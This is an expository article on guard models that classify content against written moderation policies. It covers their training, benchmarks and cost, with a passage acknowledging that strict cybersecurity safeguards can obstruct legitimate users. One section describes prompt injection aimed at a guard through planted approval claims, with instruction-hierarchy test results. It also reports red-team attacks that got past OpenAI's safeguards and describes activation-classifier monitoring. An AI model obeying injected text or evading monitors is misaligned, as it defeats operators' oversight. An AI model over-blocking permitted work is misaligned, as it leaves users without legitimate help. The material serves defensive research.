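On the first test, fine-tuning raised the larger model's score by 13.8 percentage points and the smaller model's by 11.5. Size mattered much less, perhaps because the two models use similar numbers of parameters per token. OpenAI called it especially surprising that such small models beat gpt-5-thinking, then its general-purpose reasoning model. The smaller guard beat it by only 0.4 points, though, and the technical report doesn't give the number of test items.

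Even Safety Reasoner made at least one mistake on nearly half of the items. A single error under one policy fails the whole item, so the share of individual labels it got wrong may be lower. The report does not give the number of policies per item, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy per label.

The gap between the best and worst models is 20.1 points in multi-policy accuracy, but on the public data sets it is only 4.2 points (the 2022 data) and 5.4 points (ToxicChat). OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that F1 on these sets gives credit for each correct overall verdict, so a mistake about one rule lowers the score less. Most of the texts are also probably acceptable or unacceptable under any ordinary safety policy. Llama Guard's scores on the 2022 data suggest this, since they are similar with Meta's and OpenAI's categories.

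The policies in these tests may also have limited how much careful reading could help. For ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short handwritten prompt adapted from some of its internal policies. For the 2022 data, it used its current internal policies, with one adapted to account for later changes. A guard that follows the current policies loses points wherever they disagree with the 2022 labels.

Neither public test used a policy from outside OpenAI, and the technical report does not mention any outside policies in the internal test. It also does not state whether the test policies appeared in the models' training. Some of the 13.8-point gain could therefore come from better knowledge of OpenAI's own standard, and the rest from a better ability to apply any policy the guard is given, which is what an operator with its own rules needs. Vinay Rao, the chief technology officer of ROOST, which tested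 the guard before its release, called it "skillful at understanding different policies" in OpenAI's announcement, but gave no figures.

### Cost, and the classifier in front of the guard

OpenAI acknowledges two limits, the first of which is accuracy. A classifier trained on enough good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI suggests that such a classifier may be the better choice for more complex risks. A likely reason is that experts' labels reflect decisions that aren't in the written policy, such as how the annotators agreed to treat a recurring borderline case. A classifier can learn these decisions from the labels, but a guard that applied the written policy perfectly would still miss them, and a test based on those labels would count the differences as errors.

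The other limit is that reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run the guard on everything users post. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some circumstances OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so that the user gets an answer without waiting and the system can still step in afterwards.

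Some invented numbers show what this arrangement saves. Suppose the reasoner costs 100 times as much per message as the classifier, and the classifier passes on 3% of messages. The average cost per message is then

1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 units,

compared with 100 units for sending every message to the reasoner. If the classifier passes on 98% of all violations, and the reasoner catches 90% of those it receives, the whole system catches 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 88%. The reasoner can correct the classifier's false alarms, but it never receives the violations that the classifier missed. This is why OpenAI wants high recall from the first stage and can accept low precision there.

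The arrangement also limits what an operator can change by editing the policy. Suppose the game forum uses a small classifier to find posts about cheating and account sales, then adds a policy rule against revealing the story's ending. The guard would apply the new rule to any post it received, but the classifier would rarely pass on posts about the story. The operator would need a new or much wider classifier to cover the new subject, though edits within the original subjects take effect at once. The tutorial describes a variant in which the first stage blocks obviously harmful content itself. The written policy then has no effect on that content, even if the operator has edited it to allow some of it.

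OpenAI still used two stages in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes a fast first stage that detects whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier in this stage flags the content, the system passes it to "a specially trained safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard". The reasoner decides where the chatbot's response falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes the same two stages.

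The main change is in the first tier, where OpenAI now uses activation classifiers alongside the classifiers that process text. Activation classifiers monitor patterns in the main model's internal activity as it writes. In higher-risk uses, if these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Each activation classifier works only for the model OpenAI trained it on, so every new model needs its own.

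For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. It did not report precision alongside these figures. OpenAI said the stricter cybersecurity safeguards on the largest GPT-5.6 model blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could get in the way of legitimate users.

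The reasoner in these systems has a narrower job than gpt-oss-safeguard does. OpenAI trained the reasoner specifically for that job, and it applies one company's taxonomy in two areas. Its success is good evidence that a reasoning guard can be useful in a large product, but weaker evidence that the same kind of model can apply any policy an operator writes.

### Instructions hidden in the content

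A forum's guard model reads what users post, so a post can include text written to influence the guard, such as a claim that the moderators have already approved it or a passage formatted to look like another exemption in the policy. This is a form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat only as data.

Attackers can also fool fixed-taxonomy classifiers, but those classifiers were never trained to follow instructions. A guard that takes a written policy has to follow instructions in its input to be useful, and it receives the policy and the post as one sequence of tokens. Harmony's markers identify the source of each part, but the guard has to learn in training that text marked as the user's has less authority.

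OpenAI did train gpt-oss-safeguard for this. It collected examples in which messages from different sources conflict, and trained the models to follow the system message over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's. The developer message is a middle level, for someone who builds an application on a model that another company hosts. OpenAI then tested whether user messages could get around the higher-priority instructions. The scores show the share of tests that each model passed:

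| Test | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Withhold "access granted" unless a secret condition is met | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Never output a phrase (rule in system message) | 0.912 | 0.807 | 0.793 | 0.642 |
| Never reveal a password (rule in system message) | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.930 |
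| Never output a phrase (rule in developer message) | 0.909 | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.439 |
| Never reveal a password (rule in developer message) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.921 |

The safeguard models did worse than their base models in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Some differences were small, but those on forbidden phrases were larger. When the rule was in the developer message, users got the smaller safeguard model to output the forbidden phrase in more than half of the tests. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to explain the decline.

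OpenAI ran these tests in chat, which is not the intended use of the safeguard models. In moderation, the system message contains a policy and the user message contains something to judge. Fine-tuning on that task may have made the models better at treating the user message as material to classify and worse at ordinary conversation, in which case the chat scores would exaggerate the problem. But the tests on phrases resemble an attack on a guard, because in both cases someone with low authority tries to make the model output particular words. For a guard, those words would be the label "safe". The technical report includes no test with a policy in the system message and an attack in the post, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

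The scores give operators a reason to put the policy in the system message. The smaller safeguard model followed the rule about phrases in 64% of the tests when the policy was in the system message, and in 44% when it was in the developer message. For the larger model, the difference was under two percentage points.

An operator can also write a policy that makes planting instructions a violation in itself. Groq, a company that hosts the model, gives a sample policy for this on its page *openai/gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. Under that policy, the guard classifies whether a text attempts to "manipulate, override, or bypass system instructions". This may help because the guard then has a rule that covers the attack, but it still has to process the hostile text to apply the rule.

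Tests of OpenAI's full systems show how well they resist determined attackers, but don't isolate the safety reasoner's contribution. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute the exact wording of its policies and access to the reasoner's written reasoning. In every round, the institute found attacks that worked across many prohibited cybersecurity requests, often within hours. These attacks had to get past both the main model's refusals and the monitoring, and OpenAI did not report whether any of them contained instructions aimed at the reasoner. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Two months later, four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards and found no attack that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new attacks that got help developing software exploits,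 and it added mitigations for them.

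## Training a guard to follow the text it is given

A guard learns to use its policy better when the policy changes the right answer more often during training. Such cases are rare in ordinary moderation data, because almost all platforms prohibit threats and scams and allow friendly chat. According to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026), most earlier guards trained on a fixed set of policies, so they overfitted to those policies and were too cautious under new ones. Several teams have therefore built training data in which the same content is acceptable under one policy and a violation under another.

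### When reading the policy pays

Here are two invented policies for the game forum, with the right verdict on two posts:

| Post | Policy A: no account sales; players may share exploits | Policy B: no working exploits; players may sell accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for getting inside the north tower's wall | Safe | Violates |
| "Level 80 account, message me with offers" | Violates | Safe |

A guard that ignores the policy gives each post the same verdict under both policies, so it gets two of the four verdicts right. A guard that uses only the policy also gets two right, because each policy permits one post and forbids the other.

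If such conflicts are rare in the training data, reading the policy improves the guard's score very little. The same applies to the reward for OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. Llama Guard's training created some conflicts by deleting the violated category from the list. The newer methods also change definitions, exceptions and conditions.

### Opposite labels for the same post

Chakrabarti and colleagues published a method called Contradictory Example Training in December 2025, together with CoPE, a small guard model for text. The training data covers seven harm areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and "toxicity", by which they mean incivility towards other people in the conversation.

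For each area, they first wrote a moderately strict seed policy with a definition of the harm, a list of violations, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. They then produced four variants, ranging from very permissive to very strict. To make a policy more permissive, they cut or narrowed the list of violations and added exceptions. To make it stricter, they did the reverse. They also reworded each variant, so the five policies differ in language as well as content.

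They then made much smaller edits for only some of the harm areas, writing three to five further versions of each of the five policies by deleting a subcategory or a definition. For example, they might remove one group from the list of groups that a hate-speech policy protects. An insult aimed at that group then violates the original policy but not the edited one, although the two are almost identical. One seed policy grows into roughly 15 to 25 policies, and the same posts get new labels under each.

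A moderation tool built on GPT-4 did most of the labelling. It labelled posts under two wordings of each policy, a procedure called Binocular Labeling, and people reviewed the posts whose two labels differed. Chakrabarti and colleagues revised each policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They wanted unambiguous policies because a vague one lets a model succeed by relying on general ideas of what is offensive. For the same reason, they avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended. This restriction would probably exclude the forum's original Rule 3, which depends on whether a player reported a flaw so that the developers could fix it.

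They used this data to train an adapter for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. CoPE reads the policy and the post and outputs a single token, 1 for a violation or 0 for none, in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

Where the policies in the data vary only in strictness, a guard may be able to label posts accurately without following the text closely. If each stricter policy bans everything the more permissive ones ban, the guard could rate the severity of the post and the strictness of the policy, and flag the post when their combined score is high enough. It would not need any of the policy's definitions. Chakrabarti and colleagues' claim that with clear but contradictory policies "the only path to accuracy is strict policy adherence" is therefore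 too strong for this part of the data. The smaller edits block this shortcut, because removing one protected group barely changes the policy's overall strictness but reverses the label on every post about that group. In the areas without such edits, the shortcut may still work.

### How well CoPE does on new policies

For the main test, Chakrabarti and colleagues held back a random set of posts and a random set of policy variants. The results section covers five of the seven harm areas, plus Ethos, a public set of hate-speech data. The figures are F1 scores in per cent:

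| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | not reported |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o, a far larger model, on every line. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so it was an old baseline when the paper appeared. GPT-4o scored low on harassment because it caught only 17% of the violations, although everything it flagged was a violation. CoPE's lowest score was 73%, also on harassment, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

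All the tests in the table except Ethos come from CoPE's developers. The held-out policies are variants of the same seed policies in the same format, so the test measures how well CoPE handles policies similar to those it was trained on. On Ethos, CoPE's lead shrinks to two points over ShieldGemma and one point over Llama Guard 3. Ethos may use a conventional definition of hate speech, in which case a guard with a fixed standard would also do well.

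Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a model card that CoPE's makers published in May 2026, has more recent comparisons. It describes a second version of CoPE, which uses the same training method on a newer Google model, Gemma 4. The test shares no posts or policy texts with the training data. The card also includes scores for Gemma 4 without the extra training, which makes it possible to estimate what the training added:

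| Harm area (F1) | Gemma 4, untrained | CoPE-B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Violence | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Self-harm | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harassment | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Hate speech | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Drugs | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The average gain is five points, but two areas got worse. The largest gain is in toxicity, which CoPE's developers define unusually narrowly. GPT-5.4 caught every violation there, but only 41% of what it flagged broke the policy, as one would expect from a model that applies a broader definition than the policy does. The toxicity result is some of the better evidence that contradictory training helps a guard keep to the written definition. However, toxicity was one of the training areas, so the gain could also come from practice with how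 the developers define it.

Every model had difficulty with harassment, and the best score was 0.75, so the weakness probably comes more from the subject or the labels than from CoPE's training. The card doesn't give the size of the test, but its recall figures for violence all fit a set with 39 violations. If that count is right, each violation accounts for 2.6 points of recall, and small differences between models mean little. ROOST, which added the new CoPE to its collection of open models, noted that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks for such models and that the problem is harder when each operator uses its own policy.

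### Thousands of rules instead of a few harms

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) aimed for policies that covered varied subjects rather than policies that contradicted each other. They wrote about 500 rules by hand and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined the rules into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules, and had a language model paraphrase them. The rules, such as "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion", tell a company's chatbot how to behave.

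For each policy, language models wrote a conversation between a fictional customer and a chatbot. In some, the customer tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general-purpose models judge single rules most reliably. A conversation counts as a violation if it breaks any rule. The guard gets the whole policy at once and must give the same answer. Three people checked 743 of the training labels and agreed with 92.6% of them. But because each rule was labelled separately, the guard learns little from these labels about exceptions written as separate rules. ShieldGemma has the same problem with such exceptions because it checks each rule in a separate query.

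The resulting data set is called DynaBench. Its test set has 543 conversations, which people planned in more detail, and none of the test rules appear in the training set.

Hoover and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. They used 40,000 examples from DynaBench and 40,000 from four ordinary safety data sets, whose labels they turned into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". A third of the examples included written reasoning, so the guard can give its verdict with or without reasoning.

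The second stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The "policy" in the name means the model's own behaviour, not a written policy. The model attempts the same item several times, and training compares each attempt's reward *r* with the average reward *r̄* of the group:

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model judges one conversation eight times and is right twice, earning 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for the two right attempts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. If all eight attempts are right, *A* is zero for each and the rewards don't change the model. An item that the model already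 gets right from its safety prior therefore doesn't teach it to use the policy.

The largest DynaGuard, with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 60.7% for Qwen3 of the same size without DynaGuard's training, and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. It also averaged 81.1% on six ordinary safety benchmarks. Without written reasoning, its DynaBench score fell only to 72.5%.

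Hoover and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen3 on different mixes of data, which shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. WildGuard is an ordinary safety benchmark, and the figures are again F1 in per cent:

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety data only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each, same total | 77.2 | 66.7 |

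Training on ordinary safety data barely improved the model's ability to apply custom rules, even though the data included policies. Training on DynaBench data improved it greatly and also raised the WildGuard score, even though the data contained no harm categories. Replacing half of the DynaBench examples with the same number of safety examples lowered the DynaBench score by almost nine points. Supervised training on labels alone gave 75.9% on DynaBench, slightly more than the full recipe with reasoning and GRPO. The reasoning stages improved only the WildGuard score.

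*SafePyramid* argues that DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis" make the task closer to following general instructions than to applying a safety policy. One of DynaGuard's results is consistent with this view. DynaGuard raised another model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 57.3% to 63.8% by pointing out that model's mistakes. Three other guards did not improve the model's accuracy.

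Rules about emojis are useful for training because a model is unlikely to have learned that emojis are harmful, so it has to check whether the policy bans them. But such rules never require the guard to override what it has already learned about harm. A guard could learn to look up rules on neutral subjects and still apply its own standard whenever the content looks dangerous. The ordinary safety data may even encourage this, because its policies ban harmful content and so match the guard's safety prior. DynaBench includes some test cases in which the policy permits what other settings might treat as harmful, such as anatomical terms in a medical chatbot, but these make up one of its 16 categories.

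### Rewarding the full list of broken rules

AdaGuard, which Feng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, has to name every broken rule. Its training set has 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules and consists mostly of records of AI agents at work.

They varied this data in three ways. First, they reordered and renumbered the rules and added related rules that the agent had not broken. Second, they changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy but kept the agent's record the same. Third, they changed a fact in the record but kept the policy the same.

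Suppose a record shows that an agent e-mailed a contract to a client, which the policy allows. If the policy is then changed to require a manager's approval, the same record shows a violation. If the record also shows that a manager approved the e-mail, the agent complies again. A guard has to use both the policy and the record to judge all three cases correctly.

Training again began with a supervised stage, followed by a variant of GRPO that samples eight answers per item. A completely correct list earns a reward of 1, and an answer in the wrong format, or with a rule number that isn't in the policy, earns −1. For other wrong lists, the reward is

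*r* = −0.5 + *F*set + 0.25 × *F*seq

*F*set is the F1 between the guard's list and the correct one, and *F*seq is a similar score that also takes account of the order. There is also a small deduction for long answers. If the agent broke rules R2 and R5, the rewards before that deduction are:

| Guard's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| R2, R5 | 1 |
| R2, R5, R7 | 0.5 |
| R2 | 0.33 |
| R7 | −0.5 |
| No violation | −0.5 |

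A guard that detects a problem but cites the wrong rule gets the same reward as one that misses the violation, so recognizing harm earns nothing unless the guard also identifies the right rule. The reward does not depend on whether the explanation AdaGuard writes before its list is accurate.

Feng and colleagues tested the guards on 1,000 examples of their own, half of them with violations, and on DynaBench. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no verdicts and, where the guard can name rules, the share of fully correct lists in brackets:

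| Guard | AdaGuard's own test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% (77.1%) | 76.8% (70.7%) |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% (52.7%) | 83.1% (82.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 58.9% | 51.9% |

Half of the examples in AdaGuard's own test contain no violation, so the correct answer for them is an empty list, and this inflates its score of 77.1%. The published precision and recall imply that AdaGuard returned the correct list for about 57% of the examples that did contain a violation.

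AdaGuard's training started from Qwen3Guard, a guard with a fixed taxonomy. The supervised stage raised accuracy on the new test from 58.9% to 88.4%, and reinforcement learning added only 1.1 points. In the 4-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy slightly. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the varied data. Feng and colleagues caution that they evaluated the two stages under somewhat different conditions. They also ran no controlled tests of the individual components, so we can't tell how much the edited policies contributed.

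### Pairs on either side of a boundary

*PolicyShiftGuard* trains an image guard directly on the contrast between two policies. The guard's input contains seven policies, one for each risk category, such as nudity, violence or privacy. Three AI models first record simple facts about each training image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A program then applies each policy's rules to these facts to label the image. An image of nudity in a medical textbook passes under a medical policy but fails under a strict family policy. Because nobody has to judge the image as a whole, its label changes only when the rules change.

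In the first stage, the guard learns from 3,000 such examples, with the order, names and numbering of the policies shuffled. As with Llama Guard, shuffling alone doesn't force the guard to change its verdict when the policy changes.

The second stage uses pairs. Both inputs in a pair contain the same image, but one set of policies blocks it and the other lets it pass. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training adds

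*L* = max(0, *m* − (*s*block − *s*pass))

Here *s*block and *s*pass are the guard's scores for "violation" under the blocking and the permitting policies, and *m* is the gap required between them. If *m* = 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the gap is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.4. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same score in both cases, so it always receives the full penalty, 1 in this example, regardless of its verdict or confidence.

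In the version with 7 billion parameters, shuffling raised the average F1 from 65.7% to 72.9%, but on policies from outside the training set, the score for getting both sides of a pair right fell by 9.7 points. The second stage then raised the average F1 to 76.9%. Without the pair penalty, the second stage lowered it to 59.2%, well below the score before shuffling. In this experiment, adding more examples from near the boundary therefore helped only when the penalty compared the two sides of each pair directly. In the version with 3 billion parameters, the whole second stage added less than a point.

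Written reasoning didn't help here either. In the larger model, after both stages, versions that learned to reason before answering had an average F1 of 64.6%, 12.3 points below the version that gave its verdict directly.

### The shortcuts that remain

Each recipe makes some ways of avoiding the policy unprofitable and leaves others open:

| Guard | What no longer works | What might still work |
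|---|---|---|
| CoPE | Judging the post alone | Matching the post's severity to the policy's strictness, where there are no small edits |
| DynaGuard | Relying on a sense of harm when the rules are about neutral subjects | Treating harmful content as always banned; noticing that a chatbot gave in to pressure |
| AdaGuard | Relying on rule numbers or order; detecting a violation without finding the rule | Learning the kinds of edit that its developers tend to make |
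| PolicyShiftGuard | Giving an image the same score under both policies | Recognising a familiar policy instead of working through its text |

The last column is partly conjecture, but some scores support it. PolicyShiftGuard's larger version reached an F1 of 86.8% on the kinds of policies it trained on and 67.0% on held-out ones. People were about equally accurate on the two sets, at 88% and 90%, so the held-out policies are probably not inherently harder. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each scored higher than the other on the test made by its own developers. These guards evidently learn some things that are specific to the policies and examples in their training.

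Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, go further and argue, based on tests with edited and reordered policies, that DynaGuard's training eroded its ability to reason about policies, an ability that general-purpose models retain. For their own guard, they gave each training example a different list of rules, and they require the guard to name the rules that the content breaks. But the list for an unsafe example always includes the violated rule, so the guard could still learn to label content unsafe from the content alone.

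In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, a reasoning model invents two categories for each conversation, one that would make it unsafe and one that would make it safe. The paper presents this as a way to get reliable labels without human annotators. However, a category written for one conversation may repeat its wording, so a model could succeed by matching words.

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that adding policies to the training data may have only a local effect. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,000 safety cases, presenting each case in several forms, such as a single request, a conversation or an agent's record. This data contained no custom policies. They then added examples with written policies from the training part of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for agents, and trained the guard again.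 The figures are F1 in per cent:

| Benchmark | Without added policies | With added policies |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench (agent safety) | 66.40 | 66.54 |

The guard improved by about five and a half points on the benchmark that had supplied the policies and hardly at all on the others. Pham and colleagues attribute the gain to the added policies coming from the same domain as the test. Unlike CoPE's developers, they did not build contradictory pairs, so the result doesn't show whether training on such pairs would improve scores on other benchmarks. It does suggest that adding policy text to the training data is not enough to teach a guard the general skill of following a policy.

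The guard's DynaBench score is also surprisingly high for a model trained without custom policies. In the same comparison, the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard, which was trained on thousands of them, scored 75.50%. The smaller guard may have kept some ability to read policies from its original language model, or it may have detected signs of a violation in the conversations. A fairly high F1 is also easy to get on this test, because a guard that flagged all 543 conversations would score 65.9%.

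Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 70.41% on DynaBench in tests by Pham and colleagues but 3.66% in tests by Feng and colleagues. How testers present the policy and convert the guard's answer into a verdict can apparently affect scores far more than differences between training recipes do.

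## Whether the verdict changes when the policy changes

A guard model can score well on a test of policy compliance without using the policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Llama Guard 4 and a Nemotron guard from NVIDIA, judge content with and without a written safety definition in the prompt. Average accuracy differed by at most about 0.02 on each of three data sets. This is probably because the definition resembled the standards that AI companies already train into their models, so a model would give mostly the same verdicts whether or not it used the definition.

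Even when a test changes the policy, averaging accuracy over all content can hide a guard's failure to apply the change. *Case as Judge* includes a data set of 50,000 notes in which a policy change alters the correct label of 10,000. A guard that had learned the old labels perfectly and ignored the change would get all 10,000 wrong but still score 80% overall.

### Editing one rule

A counterfactual policy edit changes one part of a policy so that the right verdict on the same content changes. Suppose the forum post about the north tower lacked its last sentence, which asks the developers for a fix. The post would still explain the exploit, so it would break Rule 1, the ban on explaining how to cheat. If the operator deleted Rule 1, the post would break no rule, because Rule 2 concerns account sales and Rule 3 only limits Rule 1. Deleting Rule 2 instead should not change the verdict, so that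 edit is a useful control.

| Guard | Full policy | Rule 1 deleted | Rule 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy | Violates | Safe | Violates |
| Treats every exploit as harmful | Violates | Violates | Violates |
| Treats game glitches as harmless | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | Violates | Safe | Safe |

Without the control, the guard in the last row would look as good as the one in the first.

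One of the two main ways researchers score such tests is pair accuracy, which counts a success only if the guard is right under both policies. A guard that judges by the content alone scores zero, since it gives the same verdict twice. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% on average. A score well below 25% therefore suggests that the guard tends to give the same verdict under both policies, and not just that the task is hard for it.

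A flip rate counts how many verdicts change, and it is easier to misread. Suppose a guard flags a share *a* of the violations under the full policy and, once the violated rule is gone, passes a share *r* of those it had flagged. If the rate counts every item that ends up as "safe", it equals

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *r*,

assuming that the deletion never makes the guard flag something it had passed. A lenient guard that flags only 20% of violations would then score at least 80%, even if it never responded to a deletion. If the rate counts only the items that the guard first flagged, it equals *r*, and the pair accuracy is *a* × *r*.

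### When the violated rule disappears

Li and colleagues ran the deletion test on conversations from DynaBench, the benchmark of custom chatbot rules that DynaGuard's developers built. For each conversation that broke one or more rules, they deleted only those rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained on thousands of custom policies, did so in only 36%.

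They measured the rate on the conversations that broke a rule, but do not state how it treats violations that a model had missed from the start. Their other figures suggest that it leaves these out and covers only conversations that each model first flagged, so a lenient model does not get a higher rate for verdicts that were "safe" all along. On this version of DynaBench, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.05% and an F1 of 26.88%, which together imply that it correctly flagged about 6.8% of all items. Roughly 34% of the items were violations, so it caught about one in five. If the violations it had missed counted as flips, its rate would have been at least 80%, but the reported rate is 64%.

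It does mean that each model's rate comes from a different set of conversations. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of pair accuracy:

| Model | Violations flagged under the full policy (estimate) | Of those, passed after the deletion | Right both times (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 64% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 62% | 82% | 51% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 53% | 36% | 19% |

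By this measure DynaGuard does slightly better than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, because it catches many more violations in the first place. That weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that DynaGuard's training "eroded" an ability that general-purpose models retain. They also did not test Qwen3-8B, the larger model that was fine-tuned to make DynaGuard-8B, so their test does not compare the model before and after that training.

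Even so, DynaGuard still flagged almost two thirds of these conversations after the rule that justified flagging them was deleted. The policy did have some effect. When Li and colleagues removed all the rules, all three models called almost everything safe, so their F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard's verdict seems to depend much more on whether it receives a list of rules than on which rules are in the list. It may have learned to treat a chatbot giving in to pressure as a sign of a violation whenever it receives a policy, and that sign is still in the conversation after a rule is deleted.

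Li and colleagues presented a rival guard, also called LPG, but did not report its flip rate. They tested it on a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and some deleted rules. LPG, which has 4 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 72.19%, barely above the larger DynaGuard-8B's 71.82%, on a test designed around DynaGuard-8B's weakness. LPG's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than on the original DynaBench, compared with a drop of 12.3 points for the DynaGuard of the same size.

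### When the policy permits what usually counts as harmful

Deleting a rule makes a policy more permissive. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested permissiveness by changing the whole set of rules. They wrote four sets, for settings such as shopping reviews and live chat during esports matches, and applied each to the same 2,000 comments. Each set allows everything it does not forbid. The shopping rules forbid all insults. The esports rules forbid hate over sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, and discrimination over disability, so they allow ordinary trash talk.

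The test covered more than 20 general-purpose models. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules, so the esports rules allowed about half of the comments it flagged. Dong and colleagues suggest that offensive-sounding words can lead a model to flag a comment even when the rules explicitly permit it.

The drop in precision is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because precision also falls when fewer comments break the rules. Suppose a model applies both sets of rules equally well, catching 80% of violations and wrongly flagging 10% of permitted comments. If 40% of comments break the rules, its precision is 0.32/0.38 ≈ 0.84. If only 15% do, its precision is 0.12/0.205 ≈ 0.59. Pair accuracy on the comments that one set forbids and the other allows would distinguish between the two explanations.

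Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built a test that avoids this problem at one extreme. Their benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images. Each pair consists of a harmful image and a nearly identical copy from which an AI image editor has removed the harmful part. People labelled all the images under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. Under L1 every image is safe, so every flag is a mistake:

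| Model | Images wrongly flagged under L1 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 53% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 55% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84% |

Llama Guard probably got its perfect score by passing almost everything regardless of the policy, since its F1 was zero under three of the other four policies. The wording of L1 may also have caused some of the errors. L1 permits all speech, even if some people find it shocking or hateful, but it also mentions limits such as incitement to violence, so a guard could have flagged a violent image on that basis. But all the models received the same text, and QwenGuard flagged far more than the general-purpose model did.

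Piao and colleagues also showed that a guard can score perfectly on one policy by learning to give the same answer every time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples labelled under L1 alone. The resulting model classified every image as safe, scoring 100 under L1 and zero under the other four policies.

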